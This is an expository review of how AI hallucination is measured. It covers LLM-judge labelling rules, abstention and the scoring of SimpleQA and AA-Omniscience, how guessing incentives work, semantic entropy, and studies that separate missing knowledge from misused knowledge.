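Two postgraduate students checked the judge on more than 120 claims from ten research answers, but on none from the legal or medical questions. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content decisions. The judge agreed with their consensus on 87.9%, and SAFE agreed with it on 81.8%. If all the judge's content errors were in the same direction, they would shift a score by about 12 percentage points.

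### Two rules behind one label

The judge's instructions can matter more than its accuracy. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied this for question answering, where the reference is often only a word or two. They write down two rules, one for faithfulness to the reference and one for factual correctness. For an answer a and a set of reference answers R:

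y_faith(a, R) = 1 if a contains at least one claim that R does not support

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if a contains at least one claim that R contradicts, or that is specific, checkable and untrue

Under both rules, 1 means that the answer is a hallucination. Suppose the question is which city the River Yarra flows through and the reference is "Melbourne". Both rules accept "Melbourne" and reject "Sydney". They also reject a correct answer with a false detail added, such as a wrong founding date. If the answer adds that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria, which is true but not in the reference, only the first rule labels it a hallucination. The second rule also accepts vague and noncommittal answers, however unhelpful they are.

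Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three common datasets and had three small open models answer each one. One annotator labelled all 900 answers under the second rule, searching the web when the reference didn't settle a claim. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.81.

Seven language models then judged the same answers under different instructions. The first instructions were to flag any claim that the reference didn't support and to use no outside knowledge. The second were to flag only contradictions and false specifics, with an explanation that a reference doesn't contradict a detail just by omitting it. When GPT-5.4 judged Mistral-7B's answers, its agreement with the annotator rose from a kappa of 0.02 under the first instructions to 0.62 under the second. Under the first, it labelled 297 of the 300 answers as hallucinations,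 including 144 of the 147 that the annotator accepted. Under the second, it flagged 40 of those 147 and missed 17 hallucinations.

GPT-5.4 was arguably following the first instructions as written. With the same instructions and answers, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a kappa of 0.69, which rose only to 0.71 under the second version. It seems to have applied the strict rule leniently. An evaluator who swapped one judge for the other but kept the same instructions would in effect change the definition of hallucination.

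The second instructions were also longer and included a decision tree, which alone might have helped. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short and a structured version of each rule for another judge, GPT-5-mini. Its kappa under the faithfulness rule was 0.41 with the short version and 0.31 with the structured one. Its kappa under the correctness rule was 0.71 and 0.74, so the improvement came from the rule.

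A further experiment tested whether true elaborations were causing the false alarms. The researchers took 140 answers that both annotators had accepted and had a language model reduce each one to its core answer only by deleting words. People checked the results and discarded two, leaving 138 answers whose average length had fallen from 48 words to 16. GPT-5-mini, using the strict instructions, wrongly flagged 52.9% of the full answers but only 23.2% of the shortened ones. Elaboration therefore caused a large part of the false alarms, but not all of them.

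### Consequences for published scores

Many studies of hallucination detectors label an answer by how much it overlaps with the reference, instead of using a language model as judge. They often use a score called ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order. Valjakka and colleagues cite several studies that count an answer as correct if it scores above 0.3 or 0.5. One correct answer in their data, a 19-word sentence about the Yarra, shares only the word "Melbourne" with the reference. It scores 0.10 in the usual form of ROUGE-L, so it would count as a hallucination under either cutoff. The cutoffs that agreed best with the annotator were between 0.03 and 0.07, and even those gave kappas of only 0.40 to 0.48.

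Another common method is to use an entailment model, which is trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Using it to check whether the answer follows from the reference applies the faithfulness rule almost literally. The entailment model in this study had a kappa of 0.05 or less with the annotator.

The published error counts make it possible to work out what hallucination rate each method would have reported. The table gives the share of each model's 300 answers labelled as hallucinations:

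| Labelled by | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 38.0% | 44.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness rule | 79.3% | 81.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4, correctness rule | 37.7% | 47.0% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness rule | 44.7% | 48.3% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness rule | 35.7% | 44.3% | 52.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, correctness rule | 22.3% | 20.7% | 12.7% |
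| ROUGE-L, best cutoff for each model | 32.3% | 26.3% | 25.3% |
| Entailment model | 95.3% | 96.0% | 96.3% |

Under the faithfulness rule, GPT-5.4 more than doubled Gemma's hallucination rate but ranked the three models in the same order as the annotator. ROUGE-L and the small judge Llama-3-8B reversed that order, giving Mistral-7B the lowest hallucination rate when the annotator had given it the highest. Llama-3-8B missed 117 of the 153 Mistral answers that the annotator labelled as hallucinations. It had passed a preliminary test of six simple cases, one for each branch of the instructions, so a judge that can follow a rule on easy examples may still fail on real answers.

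A published rate therefore depends on the labelling rule and the judge as well as on the model tested. The same applies to studies that compare methods for detecting hallucinations. If the labels penalise elaboration, a detector that just flags long answers could score well. Valjakka and colleagues recommend first checking any automatic labels against a small sample labelled by people who apply the rule that the benchmark is meant to measure.

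These effects probably won't be the same size on every benchmark. A full article would support much more of an answer's elaboration than a one-word reference, which supports almost none. The answers all came from models with seven to nine billion parameters, far smaller than current commercial models, and a length limit cut off 29% of the answers. Judges did worse on the truncated answers. GPT-5.4's kappa under the correctness rule was 0.56 on these, compared with 0.79 on complete answers.

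The comparison also relies mainly on one annotator's labels. A second annotator disagreed on 29 of the 300 items they both labelled, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be the annotator's. Nobody labelled the answers under the faithfulness rule, so we can't tell from the study how accurately the judges applied it. GPT-5.4's 144 false alarms count as errors only if the benchmark is meant to measure factual correctness.

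## Counting errors when a model may decline to answer

Evaluators use a labelling rule to decide whether a claim is wrong, but a model can also make no claim. If it replies that it doesn't know Adam Kalai's birthday, the reply is neither right nor a hallucination, and the evaluator still has to decide how to count it. FActScore leaves refusals out of its average, while most exams give them zero. Published hallucination rates also differ in how they count refusals, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two models.

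### Correct, incorrect and not attempted

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It has 4,326 questions, each with a single answer. They kept a question only if two people independently gave the same answer and at least one of four replies from OpenAI models was wrong. Error rates on SimpleQA are therefore a poor guide to ordinary use.

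One question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The grader, a language model, marks "Wout Weghorst" as correct and "Virgil van Dijk" as incorrect. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is also marked incorrect, because a contradiction counts even when it is hedged. A reply counts as not attempted if it neither fully gives the reference answer nor contradicts it, as when the model says it doesn't know or suggests a web search.

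Some replies are hard to grade. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) ran the original grader ten times on each of a set of replies and examined those whose grades varied most. One question asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department. The reference answer was seven, but the model replied that the show never gives an exact number. The reply gives no number, so it might count as not attempted, but it also makes a false claim about the show.

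Later evaluations have kept the three grades but sometimes changed the boundaries between them. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) uses nearly the same definitions as the original, but the grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026) count an incomplete answer as incorrect. If a question asks for a full date and the model gives only the right year, the answer is "not attempted" under the original rule but could be incorrect under the *Cortex* rule.

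In the original set, 119 questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas and colleagues also removed near-duplicates and corrected or dropped faulty reference answers, leaving 1,000 questions.

### Three denominators

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions. Model A gets 50 right and 10 wrong and declines 40. Model B gets 80 right and 15 wrong and declines 5. An evaluator can divide the wrong answers by three different totals:

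| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 10/100 = 10% | 15/100 = 15% |
| Questions attempted | 10/60 = 16.7% | 15/95 = 15.8% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 10/50 = 20% | 15/20 = 75% |

B does slightly better on the share of attempts it gets wrong and much worse on the share of questions it doesn't answer correctly. Researchers have published all three figures as a "hallucination rate". Liu and colleagues' HalluWorld divides by all questions, and Bang and colleagues divide by attempts.

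The same reversal occurs with real models. In Wei and colleagues' results, Claude 3 Haiku got 5.1% of questions right and 19.6% wrong, and declined the rest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong. Haiku made fewer errors per question, but 79% of its answers were wrong, compared with 56% of Sonnet's.

Someone who wants to know how often a model will mislead them needs errors as a share of all questions, while someone deciding whether to trust an answer they already have needs errors as a share of attempts. The remaining rate, errors as a share of questions not answered correctly, describes what a model does when it fails to produce the right answer. This rate can rise when a model learns more. If model A learned the answers to 30 of the questions it had declined, it would have 80 right, 10 wrong and 10 declined, and its rate would rise from 20% to 50% though it made no new errors.

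Wei and colleagues also combine the grades into an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempts answered correctly. For c correct answers, a attempts and n questions, this simplifies to

F = 2c / (n + a)

which gives 62.5% for model A and 82.1% for model B. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a new model, uses the F-score for SimpleQA Verified and describes abstention under it as "neither free nor fatal". But the F-score still rewards a lot of guessing. One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, twice its chance of being right to the numerator, so it raises the score whenever that chance exceeds F/2. A model with an F-score of 40% gains by answering whenever it is more than 20% sure. Wei and colleagues acknowledge a version of this loophole and suggest subtracting points for errors instead.

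### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, does subtract points. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. A fourth grade, partially correct, covers answers that are accurate but not precise enough, such as "25" where the reference is 24.8. With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers, and a now standing for abstentions, the two main measures are:

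Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index would be 40 for model A and 65 for model B, so B does better on the index and A does better on the hallucination rate. At launch, GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64% respectively. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, with 36% accuracy. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

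A low hallucination rate can be even less informative. In an earlier edition of its results, Artificial Analysis listed the small model MiniCPM5-1B as the best, with a rate of 1%. This means it gave wrong answers to about 1% of the questions it didn't get right, presumably because it declined nearly all of them.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. The index is now called the net score. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. The lowest hallucination rates are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+.

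In the trade report *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) gives a different figure for Carbon, writing that it hallucinated on 4.2% of factual questions in this benchmark. Voss may have confused Carbon with Argon, or used a later revision, since the article cites an update of 7 November. Dividing the errors by all questions would also give a similar figure, because a net score of 54 and a rate of 11% imply that Carbon got about 59% of all questions right and between 4.3% and 4.8% wrong.

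Other readers have misunderstood the denominator. A news article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then gives Gemini 3 Pro 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. These can't be shares of the same total, because they add up to more than 100%. If the 88% refers to the 46% of questions that the model didn't get right, the model was wrong on about 40% of all questions. Its index should then be between 13 and 14, and the article reports 13.

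### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks report only accuracy. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason hallucinations persist after post-training, because developers select and tune models for high scores. (The same paper derives lower bounds on the errors of pretrained models, a separate argument.)

Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, while an error or an "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score is therefore p for answering and 0 for abstaining. Some possible answer always has a probability above zero, so abstaining never gives the highest expected score. Even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than abstaining.

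Now suppose that an error costs L points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)L

which is positive only if p > L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the evaluator sets L = t / (1 − t). A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, 75% needs 3 and 90% needs 9. The first version of the paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but 2 corresponds to 67%. The version in *Nature* uses the correct value, 3. The first version also reverses an inequality when it describes the ideal behaviour, which is to say "I don't know" when confidence is below the threshold.

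Applied to models A and B, the formula gives these total scores over 100 questions:

| Penalty per error | Confidence needed to answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 | 80 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 65 |
| 3 | 75% | 20 | 35 |
| 6 | 85.7% | −10 | −10 |
| 9 | 90% | −40 | −55 |

A scores higher than B once the penalty L exceeds 6, because 50 − 10L is then greater than 80 − 15L. B attempts 35 more questions than A and gets 30 more right, a success rate of 85.7%, so its extra attempts raise its score until the threshold passes that figure. At penalties above 6, however, both totals are negative, and a model that declined every question would score higher than either. The table's totals hold only if the models give the same replies whatever the penalty is.

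Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can take it into account when deciding whether to answer. Some human exams do this, including India's engineering entrance exam and, in earlier years, the American SAT. They also propose changing existing benchmarks instead of adding new hallucination tests, which influence developers less.

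"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards to see how common right-or-wrong grading is. They cover science, mathematics, programming and instruction-following. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points there because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer containing hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Ten benchmarks are a small sample, but developers often quote them when they release a model.

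Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten, also reports calibration error, based on the model's stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues explain that this doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have no calibration error.

### What happens when models know the scoring

OpenAI's o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini show how accuracy can favour the less careful model. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction that errors cost nothing:

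| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, errors cost nothing | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, errors cost nothing | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without an instruction inviting guesses, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made more than three times as many errors. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini became slightly more accurate than o4-mini. Its errors rose from 21% to 77% of all questions, although neither the model nor the questions had changed. It attempted about another 62% of the questions but gained only about 6 percentage points in correct answers, so fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses were correct.

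A second experiment tested a simple way to reduce errors. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. The published scores imply these shares of right and wrong answers, accurate to about a percentage point:

| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
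|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the check improved every model's score. It also improved the scores slightly when the stated penalty was 0, but this is weaker evidence because the procedure was different, with the model choosing the better of its two answers and never abstaining.

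Stating the penalty didn't make the models decline often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so declining every question would have scored higher. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely specify a confidence threshold, which makes questions that include one less like ordinary use.

### Adoption in 2026

Evaluators had adopted parts of the proposal by late 2026. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a net score, with 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for an error. They prefer this to plain accuracy but object that the 50% confidence threshold it implies doesn't suit every situation. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* includes AA-Omniscience in its coverage of factuality.

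Tests of other abilities, which were the main target, show less sign of change. One exception is Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, which gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. This penalises errors in a test of professional work, but the penalty doesn't vary with a stated confidence threshold. In November 2026, Voss wrote that scoring refusals alongside answers was not yet standard practice in the industry.

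### Unexpressed uncertainty or a wrong picture of the world

The scoring proposal will reduce hallucinations only if models have some sign that they might be wrong. Kalai and colleagues think they often do, and treat hallucination largely as guessing by a model that should have expressed uncertainty. In their public explainer, they say hallucinations are avoidable because a model can always abstain. They add that knowing one's limits can take less ability than knowing the answer. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori. Liu and colleagues, however, hold that hallucination is fundamentally an inaccurate picture of the world, and a model with such a picture may have no sign that it should abstain.

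The consistency check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Those answers changed from one attempt to the next, which is some evidence that fits the uncertainty view. The remaining errors look more like mistaken beliefs, although two matching answers are weak evidence of a belief. The check removed only a third of Claude Opus 4.5's errors, perhaps because the model had already withheld many of its less certain answers. It had declined about 33% of the questions before the check, far more than the others.

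Wei and colleagues found a similar signal in models from 2024. The models consistently overstated their confidence when asked to give it as a percentage. When the researchers asked each question 100 times, the most frequent answer was more likely to be right the more often it appeared. For OpenAI's o1-preview, that answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy. The spread of the model's answers therefore reflected its uncertainty, even though its stated confidence was too high.

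Other errors fit the uncertainty view less well. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, although the question contained everything needed to answer it. Saying "I don't know" would have avoided the false count, but DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before replying, found the correct count of one by spelling out the word. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a poor model, meaning one that represents the problem badly. They suggest the same cause for invented references to publications that probably appear many times in the training data. Their theory therefore allows for errors caused by something like a wrong picture of the world.

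The main reply to the proposal is also that abstaining avoids a false statement but leaves the task undone, as when the cautious web agent in Liu and colleagues' example does not make the payment. Leaving a trivia question unanswered does little harm, but failing to make a payment or repair a program may do the user considerable harm.

Penalty scoring can take this cost into account if abstaining no longer earns zero. If leaving a question unanswered costs d points, answering pays when

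p > (L − d) / (1 + L)

If each error loses 3 points, deducting 1 point for abstaining lowers the confidence needed to answer from 75% to 50%. Model A declined 40 questions and model B only 5, so with this deduction the error penalty at which A overtakes B rises from 6 to 13.

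## Separating missing knowledge from misused knowledge

When Kalai and colleagues had models answer each question twice, some wrong answers changed between attempts and others stayed the same. Several research groups have built definitions on this difference. They ask a model the same question many times, sometimes reworded, and use the pattern of answers to judge whether the model lacks a fact or has it but fails to use it. The distinction matters because a model that lacks a fact has to look it up or abstain, while one that has it may only need a better prompt.

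### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is an influential early method for predicting wrong answers without a reference answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Entropy measures how widely probability is spread across outcomes. It is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as more outcomes become likely. Entropy computed directly on a model's text is misleading because "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as different outcomes, so Farquhar and colleagues group the answers by meaning before computing entropy.

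They sample ten answers to a question. A second language model then compares the answers, and two of them go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. With P(c) for the total probability of the answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

If a developer doesn't release the model's probabilities, P(c) can be the share of sampled answers in each group, which works about as well.

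One of the paper's examples is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a protein called KRAS G12C. Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers, of which six name G12C, three name G12D and one names G12V. The entropy over the proteins named is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers named the same protein and 2.30 if they named ten different ones. Entropy over the wordings would be 2.30 in all three cases.

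Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the wrong one has the higher semantic entropy about 79% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Entropy over wordings ranked such pairs correctly 69% of the time, and asking the model whether its answer was true did so 70% of the time. The grouping step can go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method treated these as different meanings and wrongly predicted an error.

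If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the semantic entropy of its answers is zero and the method misses the error. Farquhar and colleagues accept this because they aim to detect confabulations, which they define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. They treat a misconception learned from the training text as a different kind of error. But the 79% figure covers wrong answers of every kind, so it doesn't directly show how well the method finds confabulations. They regard it as a lower bound.

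### Ignorance and error

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) test a model's knowledge before looking for mistakes. They ask each question six times with a neutral prompt. If the model never answers correctly, they attribute its errors to ignorance. If it answers correctly all six times, they treat the answer as known and change the prompt to try to cause an error. They leave out questions the model answers correctly one to five times, because the cause of an error is harder to identify in those cases.

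The strongest of the altered prompts began with three questions, each followed by a wrong answer, while the mildest only asked for factual and precise answers. On questions they had answered correctly six times out of six, the three small open models made errors in 4% to 24% of cases, depending on the prompt. Even the mildest prompt caused errors in 4% to 12% of cases. For example, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox when given that prompt.

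Simhi and colleagues then added an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known facts, but only 1% to 3% of the errors from missing knowledge. Part of this gap comes from how the questions were selected. The model had just answered the known-fact questions correctly six times and had never answered the others correctly, so almost any new prompt would produce more right answers on the known-fact questions.

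Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) followed up in *HACK* by testing steering, which changes a model's activations while it writes. They reasoned that steering supplies no new facts, so it can help only where the model already has the fact. Steering removed up to 22% of the errors on facts the model had and less than 8% of the errors on facts it lacked. They also found errors that models made with high certainty despite having the right knowledge. Semantic entropy would tend to miss these errors, because a very certain model gives much the same answer each time.

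### A taxonomy based on rephrasing

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that only a confident wrong answer should count as a hallucination. (They also audited earlier papers and surveyed researchers about the word.) If a model fails to answer a question correctly in its original wording, they try other wordings, instructions and sampling settings, and give the question one of three labels:

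- **Semantic illusion:** at least one of these attempts produces the right answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no attempt produces the right answer, but the model says at least once that it is unsure.
- **Confabulation:** the model gives a definite wrong answer every time.

Under this definition, semantic illusions and confabulations are hallucinations, but expressed uncertainty is not. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's.

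Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from SimpleQA and the trivia set TriviaQA. They used 30 paraphrases of each question, three instructions and five sampling settings, which makes 450 combinations. A second labelling scheme added a fourth instruction, which invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. They then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on the original questions. The table gives the labels based on ten paraphrases, and the average results for the seven methods that rely on estimates of uncertainty:

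| Measure | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labels, no invitation | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of labels, "I don't know" invited | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Errors missed, no invitation | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed, "I don't know" invited | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Detected errors corrected, no invitation | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Detected errors corrected, "I don't know" invited | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

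These methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected and very few of the confabulations. Methods that give the model outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations, though they also corrected a larger share of semantic illusions. The detection figures are less certain because the standard deviation between methods was more than 20 percentage points for every label.

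Confabulations fell from 36% to 4% because the extra instruction changed the labels, while the answers to the original questions stayed the same. Someone who asked one of those questions would still receive a confident false answer, but it no longer counts as a hallucination if the model says "I don't know" under another instruction. This is hard to reconcile with the argument for the definition, that confident errors are dangerous because they give the reader no reason to check. Conversely, if the model replies "I don't know" to the original question but answers one paraphrase correctly, the formal rule labels the question a semantic illusion, and so a hallucination, although the original reply contained no false claim.

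Kim and colleagues recommend about ten paraphrases, because labels based on ten agreed with labels based on all 30 at a kappa of about 0.8. But they drew the ten from the same 30, so agreement was bound to rise to 1 as the sample grew. If a model answers exactly one of the 30 paraphrases correctly, the question is labelled a semantic illusion on the full set, but two-thirds of random samples of ten would label it a confabulation because they miss that paraphrase. Further paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but not the reverse. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the share of confabulations as an upper bound on the knowledge the model can't reach.

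### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Yarin Gal co-wrote both the 2024 paper on semantic entropy and the 2026 taxonomy, yet the two papers define confabulation in conflicting ways. In each of these cases, the model's first reply to the original question is wrong:

| Behaviour over many attempts | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right and sometimes wrong on the same wording | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
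| A different wrong answer each time, never right | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer under every wording | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer to the original wording, but right on a paraphrase | Not a confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| The same wrong answer to the original wording, "I don't know" on a paraphrase, never right | Not a confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |

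Both papers associate confabulation with missing knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues expect a model without the fact to pick an answer arbitrarily, so that its answers vary, while Kim and colleagues expect it to get the answer wrong however the question is phrased. Farquhar and colleagues class the sotorasib example as a confabulation even though the model sometimes names the right protein, which Kim and colleagues would take as evidence that the model has the fact. A claim that a method "detects confabulations" could therefore mean that it detects inconsistent answers or that it detects persistent errors.

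### Lucky guesses

One right answer is weak evidence of knowledge. If each guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, a model has a 65% chance of guessing right at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9^10), and a 96% chance in 30. Kim and colleagues' rule would classify most of these guesses as semantic illusions and so credit the model with knowledge it doesn't have.

The same effect appears in mathematics. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Llama 3 8B solved 82.9% of a set of problems at least once in 100 attempts, and 98.4% in 10,000. Over the same range, two common methods of choosing a final answer, majority vote and a model trained to score solutions, raised accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. If one success were enough, the model would count as able to solve nearly every problem in the set.

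Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases didn't make the right answer more probable, which is evidence against accidental hints but doesn't rule out lucky guesses. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma was right on 17% of the paraphrases and Llama on 13%, or about five and four out of 30. A model that chose at random among six to eight plausible answers would do about as well. Luck also helps to explain the gap in correction rates, since a method that merely prompted another guess would sometimes correct a semantic illusion. Luck probably isn't the whole explanation, because many of these questions ask for names or dates that a guess would rarely get right.

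In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use a stricter rule. They sample eight answers to each question and require more than half of the gradable ones to be right. If a model guessed independently each time, with a 1 in 10 chance of being right, it would get five or more of the eight right less than once in 2,000 questions. But repeated sampling doesn't rule out a guess that the model makes every time. A model that always names Paris as the birthplace of French actors will be consistently right about those born there, even if it knows nothing about them. Calderon and colleagues tried to avoid this by selecting facts that a reader couldn't easily guess from the context.

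### Knowledge that a model doesn't express

Calderon and colleagues also separate storing a fact from being able to recall it. A model *encodes* a fact if it passes the majority test on at least one of two tasks that supply the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words. It *knows* the fact if it passes on all four questions given without that text, two in the original direction and two in reverse. For example, a model may correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but not which famous band played its first gig there.

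The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of them, but failed to recall 25% to 33% when they had to answer without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model encoded but couldn't recall directly. The strongest models encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but were much worse at recalling them. Models also did worse on reverse questions, but recognised the right answer just as well when it appeared in a list of choices.

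These findings make a persistent error weaker evidence of missing knowledge. Kim and colleagues' paraphrases add no context, so an error might count as a confabulation even if the model could supply the fact in the middle of a familiar passage. But a 100-word passage also gives a model more to infer from than a bare question does, so some of what Calderon and colleagues call encoding may be inference.

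Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge without requiring the model to produce the answer at all. They take every pair of one correct and one plausible incorrect answer to a question, and use some signal from the model to score both. For a question q and a scoring method S:

K(q; S) = (number of pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher) / (number of pairs)

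A model's knowledge of a fact is the average of K over all phrasings of the question, and it is perfect if the average is 1. An *external* scoring method uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to text, while an *internal* one can also use the model's activations. The model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external method.

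One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows how three methods scored the answers for the model Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing the answer | Probability of calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
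| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. When answers are scored by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" scores higher than three of the incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. The probe, trained on other questions, ranks both correct answers above all the incorrect ones, so K is 1. That counts as perfect knowledge of the answer, even though the model would usually write "BMW".

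Gekhman and colleagues applied the definition to about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. Across three small open models, K was on average a relative 40% higher with the probe than with the best external method. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one, even though the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. A rule based on the model's replies would count these facts as missing.

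The size of the gap depends on what the researchers compared. The definition covers every external method and every phrasing, but they tested three external methods and, because of the cost, one phrasing per question. Asking the model whether an answer was true gave the best external score in every setting, and a better external method could narrow the gap further. Picking the right answer from a list is easier than recalling it, and whether this ability counts as knowledge depends on why we are measuring it. The ability matters to a developer looking for ways to improve the model, but it doesn't help a user who keeps being told "BMW".

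### Answers that change from day to day

People may ask a chatbot the same question on different days. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its staff assessed the answers to 22 questions by hand. One of their five criteria was consistency, which required a chatbot to give materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways. Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions.

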